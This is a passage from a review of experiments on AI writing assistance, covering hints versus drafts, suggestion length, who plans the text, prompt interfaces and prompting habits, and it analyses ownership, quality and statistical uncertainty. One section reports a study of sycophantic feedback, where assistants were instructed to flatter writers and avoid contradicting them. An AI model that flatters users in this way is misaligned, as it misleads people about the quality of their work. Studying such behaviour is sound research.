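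The completions in the gratitude experiment were short, and writers rejected most of them. The difference between hints and ready-made text should be clearer when hints are compared with a chatbot that can write the whole text. Chen, Rau and Ma (2025) tested this in *LLM Asks, You Write* with 16 people at Tsinghua University in Beijing, using a September 2024 version of the Chinese model Qwen-max.

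Each person wrote two short texts about their own life, with up to ten minutes for each. For one, they used an ordinary chat and could ask the model to write as much of the text as they liked. For the other, the model asked questions while they wrote and offered ideas when necessary. The researchers then compared each person's two results, which is called a within-subjects design. This removes the effect of differences between people, such as a general tendency to give high ratings, so the study needs fewer participants. The researchers varied the order of the tools so that practice or tiredness would not favour one of them.

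| Measure | Ordinary chat | Model asks questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent writing | 39% | 57% |
| Share of time spent editing | 15% | 8% |
| Ownership | 3.47 | 4.19 |
| Self-expression | 2.90 | 3.48 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 37 | 23 |
| Mental workload | 35.5 | 35.0 |

People who answered questions wrote more themselves, felt more ownership and put less of the responsibility on the model. When they reread their texts two days later, they judged the ones they had written with questions to be more authentic. Workload scores were similar, but a sample of 16 could easily miss a moderate difference, so the study doesn't establish that hints give people more ownership without extra effort.

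The questioning tool was not a pure hint either, since it would polish a writer's text on request. The employee with the broken kettle could answer its questions in rough notes and let the model turn them into a reply, so she would have chosen the content but not all of the wording. Chen, Rau and Ma reported no measure of the finished texts' quality.

*AI in the Writing Process* (Siddiqui, Feliciano and colleagues, 2025) included an unassisted group, which these two experiments lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 90 undergraduates in the US to three groups of 30. One group used a plain editor without AI, one used an editor with a chat assistant, and one used Script&Shift, an editor the researchers had built. Script&Shift let writers move blocks of text around and use separate AI helpers for brainstorming, adding detail, imagining an audience and getting feedback. Both AI programs used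 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024).

The students read a set of documents about advertising and wrote an essay of 800 to 1,000 words taking a position on the topic. Afterwards they rated three statements from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Plain editor | Script&Shift | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I felt in control while writing | 5.83 | 6.59 | 3.34 |
| I am content with what I wrote | 5.50 | 6.34 | 2.83 |
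| I would publish this under my name | 4.90 | 5.90 | 3.21 |

Students with the chat felt much less in control than students with no AI, while students with Script&Shift felt slightly more in control. Help from a model therefore does not have to reduce the feeling of control. Script&Shift's arrangement of several kinds of help suited writers better than a chat window did. But Script&Shift could also generate text, so its advantage does not show that hints are better than drafts.

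Students in both AI groups agreed about equally strongly that the AI had not replaced their writing, with averages of 5.97 for Script&Shift and 6.07 for the chat. This is odd for the chat group, who felt so little in control. They may have felt that way because they had to copy text between a chat and a document, rather than because of who had written the essay.

### Whether the text gets better

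Two trained raters scored the students' essays without any reliable difference emerging. The averages were 5.34 for Script&Shift, 5.04 for the plain editor and 4.52 for the chat. Scores varied so much within each group that an experiment of this size could detect only a large effect. For Script&Shift and the chat, the standard deviations were 2.75 and 2.59, which gives the difference between their averages a standard error of

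$$\sqrt{\frac{2.75^2}{30} + \frac{2.59^2}{30}} \approx 0.69$$

The observed difference is 0.82, with a 95% range of roughly −0.6 to 2.2 (about two standard errors on either side). Script&Shift could therefore be anything from slightly worse than the chat to much better.

The raters also classified what students did with their sources. Essays written with Script&Shift contained more analysis than essays from either of the other two groups, and more evaluation than essays from the chat group. The groups did not differ in three other categories, including synthesis. Siddiqui and colleagues note that earlier research found at best a weak link between such markers and essay grades, so more analysis does not guarantee a better essay.

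An experiment on advertising gives clearer evidence about quality. In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) had experts and non-experts write ads alone, with a model that produced a draft (a "ghostwriter"), or with a model that commented on what they had written (a "sounding board"). According to *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), feedback helped non-experts write significantly better ads and closed their gap with the experts. Experts who were given drafts did worse than experts working alone, and an analysis of the texts suggested that the drafts had anchored them to generic ideas.

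Both results make sense. A non-expert may not know what an ad is missing, so a comment can point it out. An expert already has better ideas than the draft contains, and can lose them by starting from it. But the experiment dates from 2024 at the latest, and a current model's drafts may be less generic, which would reduce the harm to experts. Its comments may also be better, which would increase the benefit of feedback.

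Feedback can also make people do more work without producing a better text. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people and flatter them. They asked 198 people to write two emails. In one, which was nearly the reverse of the kettle reply, the writer had ordered headphones, received a cheaper pair, and had to complain to customer service. Everybody wrote a first draft alone, received at least two rounds of comments from GPT-5.4-mini, and made all the revisions themselves.

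The researchers used instructions to create four versions of the assistant. An "objective" version pointed out problems directly. A softly sycophantic version began with praise and raised concerns gently, and a strongly sycophantic one avoided contradicting the writer at all. The fourth had no instructions about its manner. All four could give only feedback, so the experiment compared hints only with other hints.

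| Assistant | Words added | Gain in quality (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Softly sycophantic | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.8 | 0.24 |

People who used the objective assistant added about twice as many words as those who used the softly sycophantic one, a statistically significant difference. The final emails did not differ detectably in quality. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, emails written with the objective assistant scored 0.03 points higher than those written with the assistant that had no special instructions (95% interval −0.13 to 0.18).

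That range rules out a large advantage for blunt feedback on this task, but a smaller advantage could still be useful. The average gain from first draft to final email was 0.30 points, so a difference of 0.15 would be half of that gain. The emails were also short and fairly easy, and another language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, graded them in half-point steps, which may have hidden small improvements. Since nobody revised without feedback, part of the gain may have come from rereading the draft.

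Even so, the amount of revision is a poor measure of quality, and so is the time spent writing. People at Tsinghua spent longer writing when the model asked them questions, and they clearly did more of the work, but nobody knows whether their texts were better. Longer trials of feedback tools in real courses are better suited to showing whether such work improves people's later writing.

### Content, timing or visibility

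People usually reported more ownership or control when the help left more of the wording to them, and no experiment found the reverse. The evidence on quality is much less consistent. Feedback helped non-experts write ads, conversation starters seemed to make replies worse, and the essay scores varied too much to support a conclusion. Writers tended to like ready-made text, except in the essay experiment, where students disliked the results of using a chat.

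Whether the difference in ownership comes from the content of the help is less clear. In the gratitude experiment, the question group may have felt more ownership because they saw so little of the assistant, and writers who never saw a question had no reason to give it credit. Among people with questions, 16% complained that the assistant was unavailable, displayed errors or never appeared, compared with 11% of those with completions. Another 15% said that they barely used it or did not need it, compared with 8%.

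The difference in delay could have greatly changed how often each kind of help appeared. Judging by the pauses in the short-story experiment by Yoshida and colleagues, a program that waits 20 seconds would miss at least half of the moments when a writer is looking for words, while one that waits one second would catch nearly all of them. Suppose a writer pauses for at least one second 60 times in 15 minutes, but for at least 20 seconds only three times. She could see 60 completions with the one-second delay, or three questions with the 20-second delay. Any difference in how she felt afterwards might come from the number of interruptions.

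How a suggestion is presented can matter even when its wording stays the same. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites an experiment in which people felt more ownership when they worked the model's suggestions into the text by hand than when the program inserted them. In the kettle reply, the employee might feel more responsible for "We'll refund you today" if she typed it herself from a side panel than if it appeared in her sentence. The length of suggestions and the order of work can have similar effects.

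The content of the help seems to matter too, at least for readers. In the online discussions, people had to press a button to get either conversation starters or ready-made replies, so neither tool interrupted them. Replies got lower ratings in the groups with starters but not in the groups with ready-made replies. Timing is unlikely to explain this difference, though the buttons were in different places and the amount of use differed.

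To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary them independently. One group of writers would see questions after one second and another after 20 seconds, in the same place on the screen. Two more groups would see completions after the same delays. Content would be responsible if questions led to more ownership than completions at both delays, and timing would be responsible if ownership changed with the delay for both kinds of help. Comparing these groups with a fifth that wrote alone would show whether any of the tools raised or lowered ownership.

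Such an experiment would have to be large. Researchers would need about 190 people for each of the two kinds of help to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Bui and colleagues found on the ownership slider. Detecting whether the advantage of questions changes with the delay could take several times as many people, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own uncertainty.

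## Experiments on how much the model writes and who starts

Writing tools also differ in how much text they supply at once, and in whether its content comes from the person or the model. A program could offer the shop employee one sentence of her reply about the kettle, or the whole email. She could decide on the refund herself and use the model only for the wording, or leave both to the model. The main experiments on length used versions of GPT-3, so they are a poor guide to how well current products work. Most of the experiments on who starts are more recent.

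### Sentences, paragraphs and whole messages

CoAuthor, a 2022 collection cited in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, records 1,445 sessions in which people wrote stories and essays and could ask GPT-3 for suggestions. They accepted a suggestion 72.3% of the times they asked, yet they wrote 72.6% of the text themselves. Both figures can be true because people wrote most of their sentences without asking. For example, if someone writing 300 words asks for ten 12-word suggestions and accepts seven, the acceptance rate is 70%, but the model has supplied only 84 words, or 28% of the text. The acceptance rate is high partly because people had asked for the suggestions. In the gratitude experiment, where completions appeared unasked, writers accepted fewer than one in five.

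In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people in the US to act as staff in a legislator's office and answer three letters from the public, on subjects such as health insurance and climate change. Forty people got no help. Another forty could type "@" to see five possible sentences, which either continued their own text or answered a sentence they had highlighted in the letter. The remaining forty could press a button that put a full draft in the reply box. Another 1,000 people then judged whether the replies were helpful and reasonable, and the researchers converted these judgments to a scale from 0 to 1.

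| | No help | Sentences | Full draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for three replies | 16.4 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| Words per reply | 116 | 91 | 88 |
| Share of text from the model | 0% | 51% | 76% |
| Readers' rating | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Drafts roughly halved the time people took to reply. People submitted 26% of the drafts unchanged, and they deleted the draft and wrote their own in only two of 120 replies. The drafts averaged 74 words and the finished replies 88, compared with 116 for replies written without help. Fu and colleagues suggest that writers anchored on the length of the draft.

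Sentence suggestions supplied half the text but saved hardly any time. People spent about 3.8 of their 15.8 minutes choosing among suggestions. They accepted one only half of the times they asked, so each accepted sentence took about 23 seconds to choose. In the other 12 minutes, they wrote only about 45 words of their own per reply, or 11 words a minute, while people without help wrote 21 words a minute. Much of that time evidently went to deciding which points to cover and fitting the suggested sentences around their own. People with a draft could skip most of that planning.

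Readers also rated GPT-3 drafts that nobody had edited, so this is one of the few writing experiments with results for all three arrangements. Unedited drafts scored 0.62, slightly above people working alone, though that difference could be due to chance. People who edited drafts scored 0.69, higher than both. Fu and colleagues don't report a test of edited against unedited drafts, but their other figures can be used for a rough one. The 0.12 gap between edited drafts and unaided replies was 5.11 standard errors, so one standard error was about 0.023. The 0.07 gap between edited and unedited drafts is therefore about three standard errors.

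By readers' ratings, then, this was complementarity, achieved with less than three minutes' work per reply. But the readers could not know the legislator's real positions or whether the office could deliver what a reply promised, so a draft with a false promise could have scored well.

People given sentence suggestions felt they had written the emails, while those given drafts tended to think they had played a smaller part. People in the draft group were keen to use such a tool for their own email, but less comfortable with legislators using one to reply to them.

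Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, compared suggesting the next sentence with suggesting the next paragraph. They recruited 131 people through the health system of a US university. Each person wrote three argumentative essays of at least 250 words, one without help, one with sentence suggestions and one with paragraph suggestions. In the two essays with help, pressing Tab brought up five suggestions from GPT-3. Two raters scored the essays from 1 to 7.

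Essays written with sentence suggestions scored 0.29 points lower than essays written alone, while those written with paragraph suggestions scored 0.18 points higher. Dhillon and colleagues call this result U-shaped because quality falls and then rises as the amount of help grows. They describe a similar pattern for words written per minute.

Their explanation is that sentence suggestions make the writer switch repeatedly between her own line of thought and the model's, while a paragraph gives her a whole argument to adapt. Suppose that each request loses the writer 15 seconds by breaking her concentration, however long the suggestion is, and that each suggested sentence saves her five seconds after allowing for the time to read it. She then loses ten seconds on a one-sentence suggestion and saves ten on a five-sentence paragraph, so she works faster with no help than with single sentences,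 and fastest with paragraphs.

The evidence for the U-shape is thin, because there are only three points and the gain from paragraphs is small on a seven-point scale. The order of the tasks may also have favoured paragraphs. Of the 131 participants, 78 used the paragraph tool immediately after the sentence tool, when they had just practised asking for and judging suggestions. Nobody went directly from paragraphs to sentences. The main analysis adjusts for whether an essay came first, second or third, but not for this practice. Still, Fu and colleagues had each person use only one tool, and they also found little benefit from sentences and a clear benefit from longer text.

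The gains were largest for people who did not write regularly and for those less familiar with technology. This agrees with the advertising experiment described earlier, in which drafts hindered the experts. Suggested paragraphs and sentences moderately reduced writers' sense of ownership and their satisfaction with the essay, whereas Fu's writers were more satisfied with drafts than with sentences. The difference may come from the task, since Fu's participants were answering routine letters on somebody else's behalf, while Dhillon's were arguing a position of their own.

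### When writers turn suggestions down

*Nonslop* (Edwards and Togelius, 2026) is a browser game that gives writers a reason to refuse a good suggestion, which the experiments above did not. It is set in a future ruled by machines, and the player has to answer prompts in a human way. As the player types, a very small language model (Qwen 2.5, with half a billion parameters) displays the word it predicts will come next, and the rules forbid using that word. In easy mode the game penalises players who type it, and in hard mode it also blocks the word.

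The 74 players submitted 214 usable answers. The player never tried to use a suggested word in 73.8% of them, and tried more than once in only 7.5%. Eight players made over half of all the attempts.

| Type of prompt | Answers | Attempts per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | 17 | 0.12 |
| Observational | 43 | 0.16 |
| Personal | 45 | 0.22 |
| Philosophical | 8 | 0.38 |
| Explanatory | 67 | 0.79 |

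Edwards and Togelius suggest that people want help when a question seems to have a correct answer and value it less when describing the sky or inventing a holiday. The employee might likewise accept the model's account of the returns policy but write her own apology. However, the game doesn't show whether a player took a suggestion or already had the same word in mind. An explanation often has an obvious next word, so players would match the model more often on explanatory prompts even if they ignored its suggestions.

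The researchers also infer that much of people's acceptance of suggestions in commercial tools may come from interfaces that reward it. Their experiment doesn't test this, because no group was allowed to accept suggestions. Many answers were only a few words long, the suggestions often arrived late, and more than half of the people who tried to load the game couldn't.

Seven players answered a survey, and some said that when the model displayed a word they might have used, they replaced it with a synonym or rebuilt the sentence. Even suggestions that these players refused changed what they wrote, an effect the counts don't measure.

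### Approving, planning or working together

The length of a suggestion matters partly because a longer one leaves the writer less to plan. In *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2024) directly tested what happens when people keep the planning or give it up. They had 285 university students write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three arrangements.

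Some students were told not to contribute any ideas. ChatGPT proposed ideas, wrote an outline, drafted the story and edited it, and these students could only accept each result or ask for another. Other students thought of a story and outlined it without AI. ChatGPT then did all the drafting and editing, and these students could add nothing new. The rest worked with ChatGPT from start to finish and could write, revise or ask for suggestions at any stage.

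The students produced 549 stories. Two classmates and two paid raters scored each one from 1 to 7 without knowing how the student had written it.

| Arrangement on day 2 | Quality on day 1 (no AI) | Quality on day 2 (with AI) | Change in satisfaction with the process | Similarity between day 2 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the model's work | 4.92 | 4.77 | −0.05 | 0.779 |
| Plan alone, model drafts | 4.90 | 5.05 | +0.86 | 0.710 |
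| Work together throughout | 4.77 | 5.03 | +0.42 | 0.743 |

After adjustment for the students' verbal creativity, writing experience, writing ability and English, stories planned alone scored 0.34 points higher than approved ones, and stories written together scored 0.32 points higher. The analysis treats the four ratings of a story as if they came from different stories, which makes the results look more precise than they are. If two ratings of the same story correlate at 0.3, the standard error of each difference rises from about 0.10 to about 0.14, but both differences would still be slightly more than twice that.

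ChatGPT did all the drafting and editing both for the students who approved and for those who planned alone, so the 0.34-point gain must come from the planning. The stories improved mostly in interest and coherence, and the arrangements did not differ detectably in originality. When students could also take part in the wording, their stories were about as good overall as those planned alone, and slightly less coherent. The students improved the stories mainly by deciding what should happen in them. Planning alone is close to the reverse of getting a hint, since the person supplies the ideas and the model supplies the words.

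Keeping the planning did not noticeably slow students down. They finished their second story 36% sooner on average, mostly because drafting took 69% less time, although they spent longer editing. The time saved was similar in all three arrangements, but the standard error was about five minutes, so a difference of up to ten minutes could have gone undetected.

On a seven-point scale, students who planned alone rated their satisfaction with the process 0.68 points higher than students who only approved, and those who worked together rated theirs 0.58 points higher. Students also rated approving 0.80 points less flexible than writing without AI. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story".

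Stories written without AI averaged 0.647 on the similarity score in the table's last column. Every arrangement with AI therefore made stories more alike, and approving had the largest effect.

### What skilled writers gained from taking part

Hosanagar and Ahn also looked at whether students who wrote well on the first day still wrote better stories on the second. A student whose first story had scored one point higher than another's could expect an extra 0.20 points on the second story after planning alone, 0.18 after working together, and 0.05 after only approving. The lines fitted to the data give these predictions:

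| Score on day 1 | Approve | Plan alone | Work together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

A weaker writer lost about 0.2 points by only approving, and a stronger one lost about 0.4. Hosanagar and Ahn conclude that skilled writers need a creative role to use their skill. This is plausible but uncertain. The slope for planning alone is 0.15 steeper than the slope for approving, with a standard error of about 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

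Before writing, students also took a test of verbal creativity in which they named ten nouns as different from one another as possible. Students with average or high scores wrote better stories when they took part in the planning. ChatGPT averaged 85.7 on the same test, above the students' average of 82.3 but below the best students' scores.

The table also seems to show that a student who scored 6 on the first day did worse with AI in every arrangement. Part of that drop would have happened without AI, because a very high score is usually part skill and part luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next story. To measure that part, the researchers would have needed some students to write without AI on both days. All the unassisted stories came from the first day, so any comparison of writing with and without AI also reflects practice, fatigue and a change of subject. Comparisons among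 the three arrangements on the second day don't have this problem.

The experiment has no results for the model alone either. Approved stories come closest, but students chose among ideas and sent work back. A ban on contributing ideas is also unusual. One participant complained of struggling to redirect the plot without being allowed to give ChatGPT ideas, whereas the employee with a draft in front of her can type "offer her a new lid instead". The 0.34-point loss came from forbidding people to plan, and it might be smaller for somebody who starts from a draft but can change the plan.

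### Does it matter who goes first?

If people contribute mainly ideas, it might help to have them produce their own before they see the model's. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment that Yidan Yin and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. About 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did two writing tasks like those in their jobs. For the first, some wrote without AI, some copied and pasted an AI's response, and some used AI to develop their own ideas. Everyone did the second without AI.

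People who copied felt nearly 20% less ownership than those who wrote without AI, and scored nearly 10% lower on confidence in their own ability and on how meaningful the work felt. People who worked on their own ideas with AI did not differ meaningfully from those who wrote without it. The losses of confidence and meaning persisted after the second task.

People who copied also reported up to 29% higher enjoyment and satisfaction with the result than people who wrote unaided. When the copiers then had to write for themselves, their satisfaction with the result fell to 21% below that of people who had written unaided both times. They may have been comparing their own text with the polished one they had just pasted. The whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so it shows that the effects outlast one task, but not whether they last for weeks or years. The copiers also had to copy, whereas people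 at work can choose which emails to write themselves.

Interviews give a closer view of what it is like to write first. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a tool for people who reply to posts in online mental health communities. One button generates a complete reply, and another suggests improvements to whatever text is in the box, each of which the person can apply or ignore. Fifteen people tried both buttons on real posts, then used them as they liked and discussed the experience in interviews.

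Participants who wrote first and then asked for improvements tended to call the process collaboration, and one put the split at about 50-50. Several who started from a generated reply described themselves as proofreaders, and one of them said it might have been better to write something first and let the tool clean it up. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that who writes first matters more than how much each side writes.

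The tool helped most with getting started. Over half of the participants mainly read these communities without replying, and some of them said the tool would make them more willing to answer a distressing post. People lose that benefit if they have to write their own reply before seeing the model's. A draft saves effort only if correcting it is easier than writing a new one, and the generated replies saved one participant no effort because both the content and the wording differed from what she would have written.

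Participants also objected to AI replies for reasons unrelated to quality or order. They thought a person in crisis wants evidence that somebody cared enough to write, and that recognising a reply as AI-written would remove that evidence. They also expected that if the tool became common, readers would start to doubt replies written entirely by people. In the online discussions described earlier, people in groups with AI tools did suspect more of their companions of using them.

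Neither the interviews nor Yin's experiment can separate the effect of going first from the effect of writing more. Someone who writes a reply and then accepts three improvements has both started the text and supplied most of its words. Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) came closer in *From Planning to Revision*. They gave 253 people AI help with planning, drafting or revising a short essay, or no help. All three kinds of help reduced people's sense of ownership, with planning help reducing it only slightly and drafting help reducing it most. The people who got drafting help had gone first, since the model worked from their own outlines, but they still felt less like authors than people who planned with the model's help and then wrote the essay themselves.

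Writing an outline also protects a writer's ideas less than it seems to. Essays that the model drafted from people's own outlines contained more of the model's ideas than essays by people who had used the model for planning. An outline leaves gaps, and the model fills them. If the employee writes "apologise, offer refund", the draft may add an explanation of the delay that she didn't intend to give.

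Ownership and quality seem to depend on different things, since ownership depended mostly on who wrote the text in Gero's experiment, and quality depended on who planned it in Hosanagar and Ahn's. Students who planned alone also reported a stronger sense of ownership than students who only approved, so planning affects ownership too, though probably less than wording does.

The result for quality may not hold outside stories. Gero and colleagues found that essays improved as the model contributed more text and ideas. A short essay needs clear, relevant points, which a model can supply as well as most people can, while a story depends more on being interesting. In a laboratory experiment on creative work, Atzori, Corazzini and Maggian found that people who asked the model for ideas did better mainly because they then used more of its wording. Asking for ideas had almost no effect apart from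 that. The participants chose what to ask for, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern. Still, the results suggest that people who start by asking only for ideas may end up with a lot of ready-made text.

### Which results depend on the model

Sentence suggestions probably did poorly in large part because of GPT-3 and how the researchers used it. When a writer in Fu's experiment asked for a continuation, the model saw only about the last 30 words or word-pieces of the reply. Its suggestions were therefore often generic, and several of the five might begin with "I agree!" A current model can read the whole letter and the whole reply first. More of its sentences should be usable, which could remove the loss of quality that Dhillon and colleagues found. The writer would still have to stop, read and choose, so sentence suggestions may never save as much time as a draft.

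Hosanagar and Ahn expect better models to change the differences between their arrangements less than they change the time savings. They may be right about satisfaction, but the argument is weaker for quality. Planning by students helped because their ideas, developed by ChatGPT 3.5, made better stories than the model's own ideas did. A model with better ideas would raise the score of approved stories without improving the students' ideas. If its ideas were better than most students' ideas, the 0.34-point gain from planning could disappear or become a loss, and only the most inventive writers would still benefit from planning. The same reasoning applies to the 0.07 that Fu's editors added to the rating of a GPT-3 draft.

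People will still have the advantage of knowing things the model has not been told, such as the colleague's promise of a new lid. None of these experiments measured what such knowledge contributes, because the students invented their stories and Fu's participants only pretended to work for a legislator. At work, this knowledge may be the most important reason for a person to do the planning.

The loss of ownership should be the most durable result, because it depends on what the person did, not on how good the text is. It has already held across several generations of models. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) found that people felt less ownership of both essays and stories when ChatGPT took the lead in writing than when they took the lead or wrote alone. Gero and colleagues also found a loss of ownership in 2026.

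Just believing that AI did the work can make people put in less effort. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which 1,511 people in the US and 2,117 in the Netherlands helped with a campaign to get people to drink more water. They put in less effort when the researchers labelled the slogans they saw as made by AI. The slogans were identical whatever the label, so a better model could not remove this effect.

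Better models could still reduce the loss of ownership. *Who Owns the Text?* found that suggestions in the writer's own style restored some of the ownership that writers lost with generic suggestions. Personalisation also raised the model's share of the text by about five percentage points, without reliably improving the text's quality. Writers may therefore come to feel more ownership of their texts while writing less of them.

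Better models will probably make writers more satisfied in some ways and less in others. Students who could only approve text were frustrated partly because ChatGPT failed to follow their instructions or match the story they had in mind, and newer models do both better. The rest of their frustration came from having too little to do, which a better model makes worse. The people who copied text in Yin's study were disappointed when they returned to their own writing, and that disappointment could also grow, since the pasted text would be even better than what they could write themselves.

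Recent evidence suggests that a writer's involvement can still improve the text as well as the experience of writing it. *CoWriter* (2026) tested a tool that leads people through a structured writing process and involves them more than an ordinary assistant does. Eleven participants said they would rather publish the document they had written with CoWriter under their own name, and one chose the document written with the ordinary assistant. Outside readers also tended to find the CoWriter documents more fluent and more interesting. The study was small, and because it compared two ways of writing with a model, it does not show whether the model would have done as well alone.

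## How much work people put into the prompt and into editing the draft

A person who lets the model write the text can still shape it by putting more into the prompt and by editing the draft. If the shop employee types only "reply to this customer", the model has to fill in what the shop will offer. She does much of the planning herself if she types that the lid is cracked and that a colleague has promised a new one. Researchers have tried several ways of getting people to write longer prompts like this.

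### Making short prompts harder to send

*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* describes two experiments in which people wrote prompts and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview (2025) turned them into short stories. Everybody began with an ordinary send button, then used two versions with a gauge that filled as they typed and was full at 150 words. To send a shorter prompt, they had to fill the rest of the gauge, either by holding down the send button for up to 60 seconds or by moving a slider up and down as many as 225 times. A 30-word prompt fills a fifth of the gauge, so sending it takes 48 seconds of holding or 180 slider movements.

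In the first experiment, 29 people used the three versions as described. In the second, 30 other people also saw a question whenever they stopped typing for one second, such as "how does the relationship between the characters influence the story?" A smaller model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, generated the questions. These questions were hints because people had to answer them in their own words. The table gives medians, with ownership on a scale from 0 to 100.

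| | Ordinary button | Hold the button | Move the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in prompt, no questions | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Words in prompt, with questions | 19 | 155 | 150.5 |
| Ownership, no questions | 28.3 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
| Ownership, with questions | 39.5 | 59.1 | 49.4 |

Both obstacles lengthened prompts and increased ownership in both experiments. Adding questions lengthened the prompts by another 100 words or more, but produced no detectable further gain in ownership. With the slider, median ownership was almost the same with and without questions. With the held button, the median was 18 points higher with questions, so they may have helped somewhat, but chance could easily produce that gap between groups of about 30 people.

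The prompts people wrote with questions were almost exactly as long as the 150 words the gauge required. Some people may have used the questions just to reach that length, which would explain why so much extra text added so little to their sense of ownership.

People's sense of ownership seems to have been more closely related to effort than to prompt length. In the first experiment, ownership correlated at 0.28 with prompt length and at 0.50 with how mentally demanding people found the task. One participant felt a slightly deeper connection to the story after using the slider "since I sort of had to work for it". If moving a slider can make a story feel more like one's own, a feeling of ownership is weak evidence that the person contributed more to it.

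The obstacles led some people to write longer prompts, even though typing more took longer than waiting. Each extra word shortened the wait by 0.4 seconds, but typing a word takes 0.75 seconds even at 80 words a minute. People who only wanted to finish soon would have done better to keep their prompts short and hold the button. Over half did send their prompt without changing its length after they first met the obstacle. Those who wrote more may have found holding the button tedious, or used the time to think, as some of them said.

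Because everyone used the ordinary button first, practice may account for part of the difference. A control group that used the ordinary button three times would have shown how much. The obstacles also made people more frustrated. The researchers did not measure whether longer prompts led to better stories.

### A form that students abandoned

An interface can also require particular information instead of more words. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?*, tried this with 58 students on a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. In two practical sessions, 26 of them had to fill in a form to use a small OpenAI model. They chose whether to understand, write or debug code, then completed the fields for that purpose, and the program joined their answers into one prompt. The other 32 used ChatGPT freely, as everybody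 did in a third session.

During the second session, students with the form made a larger share of clear requests for code and typed more of each prompt themselves instead of pasting it. Both differences disappeared in the third session, when those students no longer had the form. The two groups did equally well on the programming tasks and on tests of what they had learned.

The evidence that the form made requests clearer is weak, because the p-value was 0.036 and this was one of six comparisons between the groups. If the form had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The increase in typing is less surprising, since a form with blank fields requires people to type. Students with the form also tended to use the model less. Almost half sent three prompts or fewer in the second session, compared with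 a quarter of the others.

Afterwards, 60% of the students who had used the form wanted to use only ChatGPT in future, and 12% wanted only the form. The most common reasons were that the form added nothing, that ChatGPT had a better interface, and that they were used to ChatGPT. Clear requests for code were associated with larger learning gains in the third session, but not in the second. That association may arise because students who write clear requests understand the material better. The students who rejected the form may therefore have been right that it had little value for them.

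### How quickly people settle into a way of asking

Habit was one of the students' reasons, and records of ordinary use suggest that habits form early. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 users had with a free chat service between April 2023 and May 2024. The service offered GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, and its users had agreed to share their conversations. The researchers separated the request in each conversation's opening message ("a template email for school") from the wording around it ("I need ...").

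They then counted how many different kinds of request and wording each person had tried. For the 2,032 regular users, two equations fitted the averages closely. After $i$ conversations,

$$\text{requests} \approx 0.645\,i + 0.898$$

$$\text{wordings} \approx 1.004\,\ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450$$

The number of requests grows by about the same amount with every conversation, while the number of wordings soon almost stops growing:

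| Conversations | Kinds of request | Kinds of wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

People kept finding new uses for the model, but each person kept asking in the same two to four ways. Different people's ways of asking did not become more alike, as they might have if everyone had learned from experience what works best. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people have little reason to experiment because a chatbot gives a passable answer to almost any prompt.

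People often reused wordings from their first five conversations. Those who had written "please" early on used it in 29% of their later conversations, compared with 2.5% for everybody else. Across the 13 words and phrases the researchers examined, people who had used one early were 5.7 to 49 times as likely as others to use it later.

Polite people would write "please" in both early and late prompts even if the first prompts had no influence, so this consistency doesn't show that early prompts shape later ones. The researchers tried to allow for this with a statistical model that gives each person a separate baseline tendency to use a word. But the model assumes that this tendency is unrelated to whether the person used the word early, and that assumption is in doubt. A chat service could settle the question by randomly giving newcomers different suggested prompts and comparing their wording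 twenty conversations later. The robotics course came close to such an experiment, but its students had already formed their habits elsewhere.

People's prompting habits can loosen again when they switch to a new model. When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first prompts to the new model differed more from their recent prompts than those recent prompts had differed from one another. People chose when to switch, so some may have switched because they had a new kind of task. But if a new model does lead people to experiment, its release may be a better time to offer advice on prompting than when they are settled in a routine.

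### Editing a draft into one's own style

Even with a good prompt, the draft is usually in the model's style. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested how far people can change that by editing. Participants chose six of eight occasions on which sounding like oneself matters, including wedding vows, apologies and letters of condolence. For each occasion, they first noted some invented details. They wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) turned their notes into a draft of about 150 words, which they edited for at least two minutes to sound like themselves. The analysis covers 81 people and leaves out anyone who never edited a draft.

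To compare styles, the researchers used a program trained to recognise authors. It gives two texts a score close to 1 if their styles are similar. Given one of a participant's unaided texts, it picked out the same person's other text from 81 candidates 45% of the time, when guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. These are the average scores for the occasions on which people said their style mattered most:

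| Similarity in style to | Draft before editing | Draft after editing |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's unaided texts | 0.51 | 0.56 |
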